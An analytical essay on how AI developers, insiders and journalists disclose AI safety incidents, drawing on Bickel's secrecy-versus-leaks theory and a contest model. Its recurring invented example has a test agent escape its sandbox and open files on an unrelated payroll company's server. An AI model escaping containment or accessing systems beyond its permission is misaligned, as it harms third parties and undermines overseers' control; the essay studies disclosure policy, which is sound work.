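# Optimal disclosure of AI safety incidents by developers, insiders and the press

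## What there is to disclose about an AI safety incident, and to whom

An AI developer is usually the first to learn that its system has done something it should not have done, and it must decide whom to tell and how much. Employees, outside testers and journalists must also decide what to disclose when they find out about an incident that the developer has kept quiet. Developers have a lot of room in what they disclose. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told Fried and Sabin (2026), for *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote that for now only the developers decide what the public hears about their safety incidents, which is slightly too strong because reporters have found out about some incidents before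 the company announced them.

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts outside its authorisation, or shows that a safeguard has failed. A near miss is an incident that causes no harm.

In an invented case, a developer is testing an agent, an AI system that works through a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The agent is supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but it gets out and enters a server belonging to a payroll company with no connection to the test. It opens a few files and leaves. Two days later an engineer at the developer spots this in the logs, but the payroll company hasn't noticed anything.

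If the files were blank templates, this was a near miss. If they held the bank details of four thousand people, most readers would call it harm, even though nobody has lost money yet. Definitions of an AI incident differ on which of these cases to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a report, also counts "near harm". Reporting laws differ on this too.

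There is a good argument for the broad definition. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether the ratios are similar for AI, but if they are, a definition that requires harm excludes most of the evidence.

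### Four kinds of content

The developer could disclose several things about the payroll break-in. It could reveal only that, on a particular night, an agent left its test environment and entered somebody's server. It could also explain why this happened, covering the agent's instructions, whatever in its training or task led it to leave the test environment, and why nobody noticed for two days. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs for such an explanation: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

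The technical method is a separate matter. It consists of the exact weakness in the payroll company's server and the steps used to exploit it. The identities of those affected, the company and the people whose files the agent opened, are also separate.

The cause of an incident and the method involved call for different treatment. Wei and Heim point out that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from outsiders. Everyone can learn from knowledge of a safety hazard, but knowledge of an open security weakness also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. When an agent breaks into a stranger's server, as in the payroll case, the incident is both a safety failure for the developer and a security breach for the payroll company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, notes that ordinary security reporting assumes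 a malicious attacker and a victim who operates the system, but in the payroll case nobody set out to attack anyone.

So the cause is mostly safe to share widely, but the method mostly isn't, at least until someone has repaired the server. The two overlap, because a full account of how the test environment failed to contain the agent also partly explains how to escape it.

### Five audiences

The developer could tell the affected party, a regulator, other developers, outside evaluators (independent specialists who test AI systems) or the public. For the payroll case with real bank details, a sensible set of answers might look like this:

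| | Payroll company | Regulator | Other developers | Outside evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | The same day | Within days | Within weeks, without names | Within days | Once the server is secure |
| Why it happened | In outline | In full, as facts come in | In full, minus trade secrets | In full, with the logs | In plain words |
| The technical method | In full, the same day | In general terms | The type of weakness, after the repair | In full, in confidence | The type of weakness, after the repair, if at all |
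| Who was affected | Which files the agent opened | In full | Nothing | Only what their check requires | Numbers, and the name if the company agrees |

One can quarrel with several of these cells. What matters is that they differ, and for reasons.

The payroll company needs to learn the method first because it can fix the weakness. Software security has an established practice for this called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed delay. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, covers weaknesses that OpenAI finds in other people's software and reports to the vendors and maintainers. The payroll company also needs the list of files, because somebody has to write to the four thousand people. It has much less use for details of how the developer trained the agent.

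*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest proposal for what to disclose to regulators and rival developers, an approach it calls differential disclosure. Government bodies with the security and expertise to handle sensitive information would receive the most, including how developers train their systems. Other developers would receive accounts of risks, harms and near misses if they contributed their own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Independent experts would receive roughly the same information as other developers.

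Their list of recipients leaves out the public. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 51 respondents whether labs should report accidents and near misses to state actors and to other labs, a question that Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote in their overview of incident reporting. Some 96% agreed, most of them strongly, but the question covered only two of the five audiences. It also left out the public, the audience that a leak to a newspaper reaches.

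Outside evaluators are useful because they can vouch for an account without releasing the evidence behind it. In the payroll case, an evaluator could read the logs and tell everyone else whether they support the developer's explanation. How much an evaluator can disclose depends on its contract. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such groups, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It can publish what its staff hear from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

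Timing is often the hard part of disclosing an incident to the public. In September 2026 OpenAI set out its procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI means to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track for which OpenAI set no fixed timetable, as Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A third party is anyone affected by the incident or its disclosure other than the developer, an insider or the publisher.

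The payroll break-in would land on the slow track. One decent reason for this is that the company needs time to repair its server before strangers read about the break-in. Haste is also a risk. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that deadlines which presume a finished analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. Still, the open-ended delay applies to exactly the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake, and a reason to delay telling the public does not justify a delay in telling the payroll company.

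With four kinds of content and five audiences, one event involves twenty disclosure decisions, each of which includes when to disclose. Asking whether AI companies should disclose more is too coarse to settle them. Optimal disclosure means choosing what to reveal, to whom, when and in what detail so as to do the most good for everyone affected. Over-classification, a term borrowed from state secrecy, here means a company keeping information confidential when disclosing it would do more good than harm. Over-disclosure means releasing information when doing so does more harm than good, and it includes false or misleading alarms.

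A developer can make both errors in the same incident. It might proudly publish a technical article on how its agent got through the payroll company's defences, but never tell the four thousand people that the agent opened their files.

### What disclosure is good for, and what it costs

The most urgent benefit of disclosure is warning the people whose bank details the agent saw, so that they can watch their accounts. The next is repair, since the payroll company can fix its server and the developer can fix its test environment. Other developers, who may run similar tests, can learn from the failure and avoid repeating it. Disclosure also lets customers, courts and regulators hold the developer to account, and gives lawmakers evidence.

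Some evidence suggests that accountability changes conduct. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of American rules that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because the rules deterred careless practice. Data breaches are similar to the payroll case but much less like many other AI incidents.

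Learning from incidents conflicts with holding people accountable for them, because people who expect a fine for reporting a mistake report fewer mistakes. Wei and Heim mention a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them.

Disclosure can also harm bystanders or everyone. Publishing the method of a break-in can help criminals attack every other company that runs the same software. The payroll company may lose clients over a break-in that was not its fault. Too many trivial reports can cause a serious one to be missed, so the Frontier Model Forum treats over-sharing as a danger alongside under-sharing. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to publish test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly, which would leave less to disclose.

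Other costs fall on the developer alone, such as a damaged reputation, lawsuits and rivals learning its trade secrets. These should weigh less in optimal disclosure than they do in the developer's own calculation. If customers leave after learning something true about the product, the developer's loss is partly its competitors' gain and partly an intended effect of disclosure. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage that Stein-Perlman and colleagues reproduce, that the organisation sharing an incident bears the costs of reporting it, while the benefits spread to everyone who learns from it. They thought developers would, by default, report mainly good news.

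### Who knows what, and what holds insiders back

The developer has the logs and knows the most about an incident, but it still misses things. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents. The developer wants to protect its reputation and its secrets, but it also has reasons to disclose. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that these companies fear their staff will conclude they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

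An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of the incident. The engineer who found the payroll break-in may know everything about the logs but not whether the legal department has called the payroll company. Insiders may want the danger dealt with, want the public to know, or have a grievance. A journalist knows what sources pass on, can rarely check it against the logs, and wants to publish a true story before competitors do. The payroll company has the most to lose but may not know about the incident.

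Any release of confidential information without the developer's permission is a leak, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to management, an authority or the public. Only some whistleblowing involves a leak, since an engineer who reports a danger to her manager has not leaked anything.

Several things stop her from going further. She has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as an example of misconduct. She could also face legal action under trade-secret law. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not protect someone who gives the same document to a newspaper,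 and a near miss may not have broken any law. She also risks losing money if she is fired, because much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares that vest only after some years of service, and employees who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested shares.

Reporting a concern only inside the company doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most people probably raise a concern with their managers first, so this figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than going outside. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reads OpenAI's recent dismissals as a warning about self-policing, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and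 so isn't a neutral observer.

The developer is harmed by disclosure and gets little of the benefit, so it leans towards silence. An insider who has already accepted the risks and a reporter who faces few of them lean towards publication, and neither suffers if it hurts the payroll company. None of them is aiming for the best outcome for everyone. Their errors may also affect different people, since the developer may fail to tell the payroll company while the newspaper tells the public too much. Yet according to an argument first made about government secrets, a contest between opposing biases can still lead to nearly the right level of disclosure.

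## The case for letting secrecy and leaks balance each other

The idea that secrecy and leaks can balance each other comes from Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor who defended the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, a government contractor, had given the newspaper a secret official history of the Vietnam War. After the first instalments appeared, the Justice Department went to court to stop the rest. Bickel told the Supreme Court that the orders halting publication were invalid because Congress had passed no law that let the President seek them, according to Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine.

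The newspaper won, but the Court's opinion was only four paragraphs long. It held that the government "carries a heavy burden" when it tries to stop publication, but did not define that burden. McCraw and Gikow (2013), in *The End to an Unspoken Bargain*, list the questions the Court did not settle, including whether the government could punish a newspaper after publication.

Bickel came to think that this vagueness was a strength. In *The Morality of Consent* (1975) he described an arrangement in which the government may withhold what it likes and prosecute officials who leak, but may hardly ever stop or punish the press. Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, notes that Bickel allowed an exception for a narrow class of very serious harms, such as threats to a military operation under way. Bickel thought that an "unruly contest" between a government inclined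 to secrecy and journalists inclined to disclosure would produce an "optimal" level of disclosure overall.

He had several reasons for preferring this to a rule about which secrets the press may print. He argued that a government that can both withhold information and censor the press has too much power. If it can do neither, officials have too little privacy to make decisions and the press has too much power. Letting the government withhold but not censor avoids both outcomes. He also thought that privacy and public discourse were "ultimately irreconcilable", so any rule clear enough to settle cases would sacrifice one to the other. In a 1972 essay, he wrote that the most secure freedoms are those that are "neither challenged nor defined", and a rule that defines what the press may print also defines what it may not.

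A further argument for Bickel's position is that decisions about leaks draw on the knowledge of several people. Suppose an official finds a memo about a secret programme that looks unlawful. She could go to prison for leaking it, so she has a reason to keep quiet unless it seems important. The reporter she approaches has to decide whether readers need to know, and he will probably ask the government for its side. Officials who want to keep a detail out of the newspaper then have to explain what damage it would do. By the time the story appears, people with different knowledge and opposed interests have all influenced it, and nobody had to write a test in advance to fit every secret.

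The threat of punishment discourages trivial leaks, and the protection of the press prevents the government from suppressing a story once it has leaked. The threat is a crude filter, though, because people's willingness to risk prison depends on their temperament and grudges as well as on the importance of the secret. McCraw and Gikow also point out that the law gives leakers no public-interest defence. Newspapers don't have to justify their decision to publish.

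### Why opposite biases might cancel out

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, called Bickel's idea "an equilibrium theory" in a 1986 article. By his description, which McCraw and Gikow quote, the system will benefit the public "as if by an invisible hand" if the press and the government both follow their self-interest. The phrase comes from Adam Smith's account of markets. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no party can gain by changing only its own conduct, and it can be a bad one. For example, herders who graze too many cattle on a shared pasture will ruin it, but no single herder gains by holding back.

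Vermeule argues that any justification of this sort needs a process in which people pursuing their own aims produce a stable pattern that none of them intended, a social benefit of that pattern, and a mechanism that explains why the process should produce the benefit. An argument with all three is coherent, though it may still be false. He considers any other argument of this sort spurious, and perhaps ideological.

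Bickel's theory describes a plausible process and a recognisable benefit, a workable mix of public debate and private deliberation, but its mechanism for getting from one to the other is weak. In a competitive market, that mechanism is price. A baker who wastes flour has to pay for it, so his private costs match the cost to everyone else. Vermeule applies this test to James Madison's similar argument, though not to Bickel's. Madison argued that the branches of government will protect liberty by checking each other's ambitions. Vermeule concludes that this argument fails because bargaining between institutions has nothing like a price to align their private costs with the costs to society.

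The same objection applies to the contest over secrets. A newspaper doesn't bear the harm its story does to a stranger, and an official doesn't bear what the public loses by not knowing. Two opposed biases guarantee only that the outcome will fall between what the two sides want, which leaves almost every outcome open if one side wants to publish nothing and the other wants to publish everything. The contest settles near the best level of disclosure only if the two sides' strengths happen to be in the right proportion, or if something moves them towards that proportion.

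Economists have found a mechanism that could help secrecy and leaks balance each other. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can reach the right decision using only what self-interested parties choose to show her. In their model, the parties can stay silent but can't lie, because she can check their claims.

A single informed party is sometimes enough to get a decision-maker the facts. If she knows what the party could have shown her and what it wants her to decide, she can treat its silence as bad news, so the party does better to reveal the facts than to let her assume the worst. A less sophisticated decision-maker needs competition between informed parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever she is about to make the wrong decision, at least one party must prefer the decision she would make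 with full information, which gives that party a reason to produce the evidence that corrects her.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), explained why two partisans may also find more evidence than one neutral investigator. The following example applies their reasoning with invented numbers. Someone has to decide what to do with a secret document, and the default is to publish part of it. There may be evidence for publishing all of it and evidence for publishing none of it. Searching for either kind takes €1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. Evidence for only one side moves the decision to that side, while evidence for both cancels out and leaves the default in place. Nobody can observe effort, so pay can depend only on the decision.

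Suppose a single inquirer gets a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the default. Searching for evidence on one side gives her a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both sides raises that to only 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the decision stays at the default if she finds evidence for both. For the second search to be worth its €1,000 cost, the bonus must be about €8,300, for an average payout of €3,500. Two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, would cost €2,000 on average in total, since each wins 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7) and needs a bonus of about €4,800. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no bonus would persuade the single inquirer to do both.

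This is the best available argument that partisanship can serve the truth, but it depends on conditions that the contest over secrets meets only in part. The evidence has to be checkable, and while a leaked document is easy enough to check, a source's recollection of a meeting often isn't. Both sides need access to the facts, but a reporter usually has only what a source passed on. The suspicious decision-maker has to know that there is something to reveal, so silence about a secret programme that nobody suspects won't arouse suspicion. Most importantly, both models have somebody who hears the evidence and then decides. In Bickel's contest, the newspaper both argues for publication and makes the decision, and it can't take a secret back afterwards.

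### Did the contest work because both sides held back?

Vermeule quotes two objections from Sunstein's article. One is that the theory is "impressionistic" and depends on unsupported and unlikely premises. The other is that it requires a government and a press in constant conflict, which is "both odd and inaccurate". In practice the press sometimes respects good reasons for secrecy, and the government often discloses things by choice. Sunstein argued that the model breaks down if the parties' incentives differ greatly from what the theory assumes.

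Vermeule thinks the second objection conflates two claims. Sunstein finds all-out conflict between the two sides disturbing to imagine, and he also observes that their restraint keeps the contest from working as designed. Someone who believed in the contest could accept the second claim and conclude that the two sides should stop holding back. On this view, a newspaper that withholds a story out of civic duty is obstructing a useful process.

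McCraw and Gikow take nearly the opposite position. McCraw was a senior lawyer at the New York Times and Gikow a fellow there, so they had inside knowledge and a reason to think well of how newspapers handle secrets. They argue that the arrangement worked for about forty years because of an unspoken bargain. The government seldom prosecuted leakers and never prosecuted publishers, and editors listened to officials before publication and left out details that might endanger lives. McCraw and Gikow note that Bickel himself admitted the system sometimes depended on "forbearance", which he treated as a minor point but they consider central.

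Their main example is the National Security Agency's monitoring of phone calls into the United States without court approval. The Times learned of the programme in 2004 but held the story for more than a year because officials persuaded its editors that publishing would damage the fight against terrorism. It published in December 2005, after learning that people inside the government seriously doubted whether the programme was legal. The story concentrated on the legal dispute and left out operational details. The government opened a leak investigation but charged no official.

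In 2010 the Times obtained a large set of American diplomatic cables through WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret material from anonymous sources. Officials asked the newspaper to withhold three kinds of material. It agreed to withhold what could endanger individuals and some of what could disrupt sensitive operations, but little of what could embarrass diplomats. Even Ellsberg, who gave journalists 43 volumes of the Vietnam history, kept back four about diplomacy because he feared that publishing them would do harm.

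These cases show that bargaining can sort information by content, which an all-or-nothing fight would not do, but they are weaker evidence that it sorted the information correctly. The delay protected a useful tool if officials were right about the phone monitoring, but otherwise it hid a possibly illegal programme for another year from the people it affected. McCraw and Gikow accept that nobody can show from the record that the public benefited on balance, since nobody outside the government knows what stayed secret.

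The restraint does not necessarily count against Bickel, either. McCraw and Gikow explain much of it by self-interest. Newspapers need the public's goodwill to fend off restrictive laws, and they lose it if they seem reckless. Governments want to avoid ugly public fights over press freedom, and officials leak for their own purposes too. Because the two sides deal with each other regularly, they also have reasons for restraint that strangers would not. So the equilibrium may have existed all along in a milder form than the fight Bickel described.

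A bargain like this works badly when only one side keeps to it. Vermeule illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Jon Elster. Two boys find a cake. One wants all of it and the other wants to share it equally. An adult tells them to compromise and gives the first boy three quarters. The second boy had already conceded half, and the compromise made him concede more. Similarly, if a newspaper that weighs security honestly meets halfway with officials who want everything kept secret, too much stays hidden.

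Vermeule calls this the dilemma of second best. Full restraint by both sides might be best, restraint by neither next best, and restraint by only one side worst. He adds that one-sided restraint needn't turn out so badly, because the result depends on which side holds back. But a reformer who makes one party more responsible can't assume that the whole system will improve. He sees a related dilemma in the norms themselves. Good faith helps where a market or contest works badly and gets in the way where it works well, but people can't switch their scruples on and off to suit the setting.

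By 2013 McCraw and Gikow thought the bargain was breaking down. Security officials and others had estimated that between 50% and 90% of government documents were wrongly classified. Publishers such as WikiLeaks had mostly rejected the newspapers' code of restraint, and the Obama administration was prosecuting leakers at an unprecedented rate. The American Constitution Society (2017) reported that the next administration had also signalled that it would aggressively pursue leaks to the press.

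### Why governments put up with leaks

Prosecutions had been rare before that. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counted roughly a dozen in the 96 years since Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, the main law against leaking, and eight of those came under Obama. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial would expose more secrets. Pozen thinks this is only part of the reason. According to Sagar (2013), in a reply titled *Creaky Leviathan*, Pozen's evidence includes that agencies report only a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department, and that the department seldom uses subpoenas, its most powerful tool for finding the source.

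Pozen's explanation is that leaks are useful to senior officials, who often want information to come out without having to acknowledge it. They plant some stories outright, and many others come from officials with partial or unclear permission. Pozen coined the word "pleaks" for these. American officials could, for example, describe the country's covert drone programme to reporters and shape opinion about it without the diplomatic and legal risks of confirming that it existed. If the government punished every real leak, readers would know that any unpunished story was a plant, so some real leakers have to go unpunished. Tolerating leaks also placates critics in Congress and the press, and makes a secretive executive look more trustworthy.

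If Pozen is right, Bickel's contest was partly staged, because the government helped decide how much leaked and the level suited senior officials. Pozen thinks the public gains from this too, but he calls citizens "derivative beneficiaries", and his account gives no reason to think the level that suits the executive is best for everybody else. He also reads Bickel's defence of the system as "self-consciously ambivalent", which is a good reason not to treat Bickel as a believer in perfect balance.

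Sagar doubts that the tolerance was deliberate, because informed observers can often guess who planted a story by asking whom it helps, so letting real leakers go unpunished does little to disguise planted stories. He thinks governments were unable to stop damaging leaks. Heavy use of subpoenas would push leakers towards foreign publishers, and the press and campaigning groups punish any administration that cracks down. This reading supports Bickel's view better, since it leaves two real opponents, each limiting the other. But Sagar also thinks no one can judge the overall results, partly because intelligence agencies rarely give a full account of the damage leaks do.

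Vermeule reaches the same problem through a different argument and calls it the dilemma of verification. Defenders of a contest often value it because it brings out information that no single person or office has, but this means that no one has an independent standard for checking the result. He adds that this leaves the theory's supporters no better able to prove it than its critics are to disprove it. Sunstein was right that Bickel offered little evidence for the theory, but that does not show the theory is wrong.

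### From the government to the AI developer

Bickel and his critics wrote about the American government, so applying the argument to AI developers extends their work, but the contest between secrecy and leaks is similar in outline in both settings. In *The Role of News Leaks in Governance*, Kielbowicz (2006) reserves the word "leak" for government sources but refers readers to Dworkin and Callahan's 1993 study of employees who take company matters to the media, which notes important parallels.

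| | American government | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Power to withhold | Classification | Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law |
| Risk to the insider | Prosecution, loss of career | Dismissal, lawsuits, loss of unvested shares |
| Position of the press | Strong constitutional protection | Much the same, though courts have tested it less |
| Outsiders' right to ask | Freedom of Information Act, with wide exemptions | None in general, apart from specific reporting laws |
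| Unintended readers of a leak | Foreign powers | Rival developers and criminals |
| Who can act on what comes out | Voters, Congress, courts | Customers, staff, investors, regulators, courts |

The split between an exposed source and a protected publisher carries over best to AI companies. An engineer is bound by a confidentiality agreement that the reporter she talks to never signed. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a case that McCraw and Gikow discuss, the Supreme Court held that a radio station could broadcast a phone call that someone else had intercepted illegally. The decision was narrow, but it protected publishing truthful information about a matter of public importance, which would seem to include an AI system breaking into a stranger's server. The press may also be on firmer ground against a developer than against the state, because a company can't usually claim that a story threatens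 national security.

Companies lose control of secrets for some of the same reasons governments do. Fenster (2014), in *The Implausibility of Secrecy*, argues that governments lose control of information through mistakes and open sources as well as through leaks. An organisation that can't fully control how information moves internally is unlikely to stop it from getting out. He limits his conclusions to the American government, but he bases them on how all large organisations with complex tasks behave. An AI developer is far smaller, and perhaps only a handful of its people know about a given incident, which makes the secret easier to keep and a leaker easier to identify.

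Federal agencies all classify information under the same executive order, but each AI developer writes its own confidentiality agreements and decides how strictly to enforce them. This difference could distort the balance between secrecy and leaks. If one company lets its staff discuss incidents freely and another dismisses anyone who does, reporters will hear more about the first, even if the second has the worse record. Readers may then conclude that the more open company is more dangerous, which gives that company a reason to tighten its rules.

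Competition could also help. A rival that learned of an incident would have a strong reason to publicise it, and so might serve as the opposed party that Milgrom and Roberts's model requires. But rivals seldom know about each other's incidents, and each has incidents of its own that it would rather not discuss. Vermeule quotes Adam Smith's remark that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public". An industry in which developers keep quiet about each other's failures would also be an equilibrium.

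The insiders' own interests are a bigger difference. Unlike a civil servant, an AI engineer may hold stock in their employer that loses value if the public learns what happened. This gives the employees the contest relies on to push for disclosure a financial reason to side with management. On the other hand, a skilled engineer can find work elsewhere more easily than a dismissed intelligence officer can, and some people join these companies because they worry about the dangers of AI. Which effect is stronger isn't obvious and probably varies a good deal between employees.

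Pozen's account suggests that developers will tolerate leaks less than governments have. A government plants stories because openly confirming a covert programme has legal and diplomatic consequences. A company that wants good publicity can publish a blog post, so it has less use for the ambiguity that unpunished leaks provide. That largely removes the main reason for leniency, although some of Pozen's other reasons still apply, since a company that hunts down leakers looks as if it has something to hide and may upset the staff it wants to keep. OpenAI's written policy of treating media leaks as misconduct and its recent dismissals are consistent with a lower tolerance for leaks.

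AI developers also don't face elections. Bickel valued disclosure because citizens govern themselves, need to know what officials do in their name, and can remove those officials. Disclosure about an AI developer has to work through customers who leave, staff who resign, courts and regulators, and some of these respond slowly or not at all. A business customer with a long contract may be unable to leave, and the four thousand people in the payroll case were never the developer's customers. The same amount of disclosure may therefore do less good than it would in politics, unless it reaches somebody with the power to act.

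The benefit of disclosure is also different here. Bickel was concerned with how much the public learns, but the best disclosure of an AI incident depends on the audience and the kind of information, as the payroll case showed. A contest between secrecy and leaks in the press mostly determines what the public hears. Even if it works perfectly, other developers will learn about the incident only when the public does, and without the logs that would help them most.

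One of the difficulties is smaller for AI developers than for governments, because an agent that gets out of its test environment usually leaves records. An outside evaluator with access to those records could count the incidents the developer never announced, which would supply some of the independent evidence that Vermeule thought was missing. The count would replace guesses about how much stays hidden, but it wouldn't show whether each silence was justified.

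The bargaining that McCraw and Gikow describe could also work for AI incidents. If a reporter heard about the payroll break-in and called the developer, the developer could ask the reporter to withhold the technical method until the payroll company had repaired its server. A responsible newspaper would probably agree. It would also leave out the names of those affected, but it would still explain why the agent escaped, however embarrassing the explanation. That is close to a sensible outcome for the public, and the two parties would have reached it without any rule. An insider who posts the logs online herself skips this bargaining, as WikiLeaks sometimes did.

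But only the developer and the reporter take part in this conversation. When the Times discussed the diplomatic cables with officials, the officials argued on behalf of people whom publication might endanger, as governments are supposed to do. The developer has no such duty to the payroll company. It will speak up for the company where their interests coincide, as they do over the technical method. But their interests may well conflict over telling four thousand people that a stranger's software has read their bank details, and neither the developer nor the reporter has to consult anyone affected.

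## A model of the contest, and what third-party harm changes

The small model below illustrates what would have to be true for the contest to end near the best level of disclosure. All its numbers are invented.

Insiders and journalists form one side, the leakers. They spend effort l on getting information out, which covers finding documents, checking them and running risks. The developer spends effort s on keeping it in, through lawyers, access controls and leak investigations. The share of the information that comes out, d, is the leakers' part of the total effort:

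d = l / (l + s)

If the leakers spend one unit and the developer three, a quarter of the information comes out. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced the formula in 1980 while studying rent-seeking, the competition for privileges such as a monopoly. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the same framework to elections, lawsuits and lobbying. In its lobbying example, two opposing sides try to move a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, much as leakers and developers do with disclosure.

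The model needs six more quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | What full disclosure is worth to the leakers | 4 |
| C | What full disclosure costs the developer | 6 |
| k | What a unit of effort costs the leakers (1 without reprisals) | 1 |
| B | Benefit of disclosure to everyone | 40 |
| H | How fast harm to the developer, insiders and publisher grows | 100 |
| T | How fast harm to third parties grows | 0 at first |

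G and C are small next to B and H because they include only the personal gains and losses of the people deciding how hard to fight. A manager who tries to stop a leak would not personally bear most of the company's losses from it.

The leakers gain Gd and pay kl. They add effort until one more unit brings in no more than it costs. An extra unit from them raises d by s/(l + s)², so they stop where Gs/(l + s)² = k. An extra unit from the developer lowers d by l/(l + s)², so the developer stops where Cl/(l + s)² = 1. In equilibrium both conditions hold at once. Dividing the first by the second gives l/s = G/(kC), and therefore

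d = G / (G + kC)

With the numbers in the table, d is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. The leakers' effort is 0.96 and the developer's is 1.44, and neither can do better by changing only its own effort. Corchón proves that a contest of this kind has only one equilibrium. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a formula for any number of contestants that produces the same share when there are two.

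Only the ratio between the stakes affects the share, so doubling both G and C leaves it at 0.4. The number of insiders who know about the incident doesn't matter either, as long as each unit of effort is equally hard. Corchón shows that the number does matter if each unit of effort a person makes is harder than the last. A larger group then makes more effort in total, although each member makes less, so a developer could reduce leaks just by telling fewer people.

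### When the equilibrium is also the optimum

Before subtracting anyone's effort, the value of disclosure to society is

Bd − (H + T)d²/2

The benefit is proportional to the level of disclosure, d, but the harm grows with its square, so most of the damage comes from the last details released. A newspaper does less harm by reporting a break-in, for example, than by printing the method. As disclosure increases, benefit rises at a rate of B and harm at a rate of (H + T)d. The best level is where these rates are equal, at d = B/(H + T), or full disclosure if B is larger than H + T.

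The analysis depends on treating d as a share. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the result of such a contest can be either a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it. Full disclosure is worth 40 − 50 = −10, so if d were the chance that everything comes out, the average value would be −10d and the best value of d would be zero. The model therefore suits contests over how much comes out, but it would mislead about a single document that either leaks or doesn't.

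With no third-party harm, the optimum is 40/100, or 0.4, the same as the equilibrium, and disclosure is worth 8. This looks like Bickel's result, but it is a coincidence of the numbers. The two agree only if

kC/G = (H + T)/B − 1

The left side contains what the contestants care about and what they lose by leaking, while the right side contains the effects of disclosure on everyone. Both sides equal 1.5 here, but nothing in the model would make them equal again if one changed. Suppose the developer becomes famous and a story about it is worth more to a newspaper, so that G rises from 4 to 9. Disclosure is then 0.6, although the public needs no more information than before. Vermeule found this gap in similar arguments, where no price connects private costs to social ones.

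The contest doesn't have to match the optimum exactly, though. The value lost is (H + T)/2 times the square of the gap between the two. When T is zero, missing the best level by 0.05 loses about 0.1 out of 8, and missing it by 0.2 loses 2. So a defender of the contest needs to show only that the stakes are roughly in proportion, which is much easier to believe than perfect balance.

### Adding harm to third parties

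Suppose that disclosure also hurts people outside the contest, who in the payroll case might be other companies that run the same vulnerable software. Setting T at 60 lowers the optimum to 40/160, or 0.25. The contest still gives 0.4, because the contestants don't take T into account. Disclosure is then worth 3.2, compared with 5 at the optimum. A gap of a given size from the optimum also reduces the value of disclosure by 60% more than it did without third-party harm.

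Silence can also hurt third parties, such as the people whose bank details the agent opened. In the model, this harm raises B, because disclosure would prevent it. If preventing it adds 24 to the benefit, B becomes 64 and the optimum returns to 0.4, even with T at 60. A larger addition would push the optimum above the level of disclosure the contest produces. So third-party harm by itself doesn't imply that the contest produces too much disclosure. It could produce too much or too little, depending on whether disclosure or silence harms outsiders more, which has to be established with evidence.

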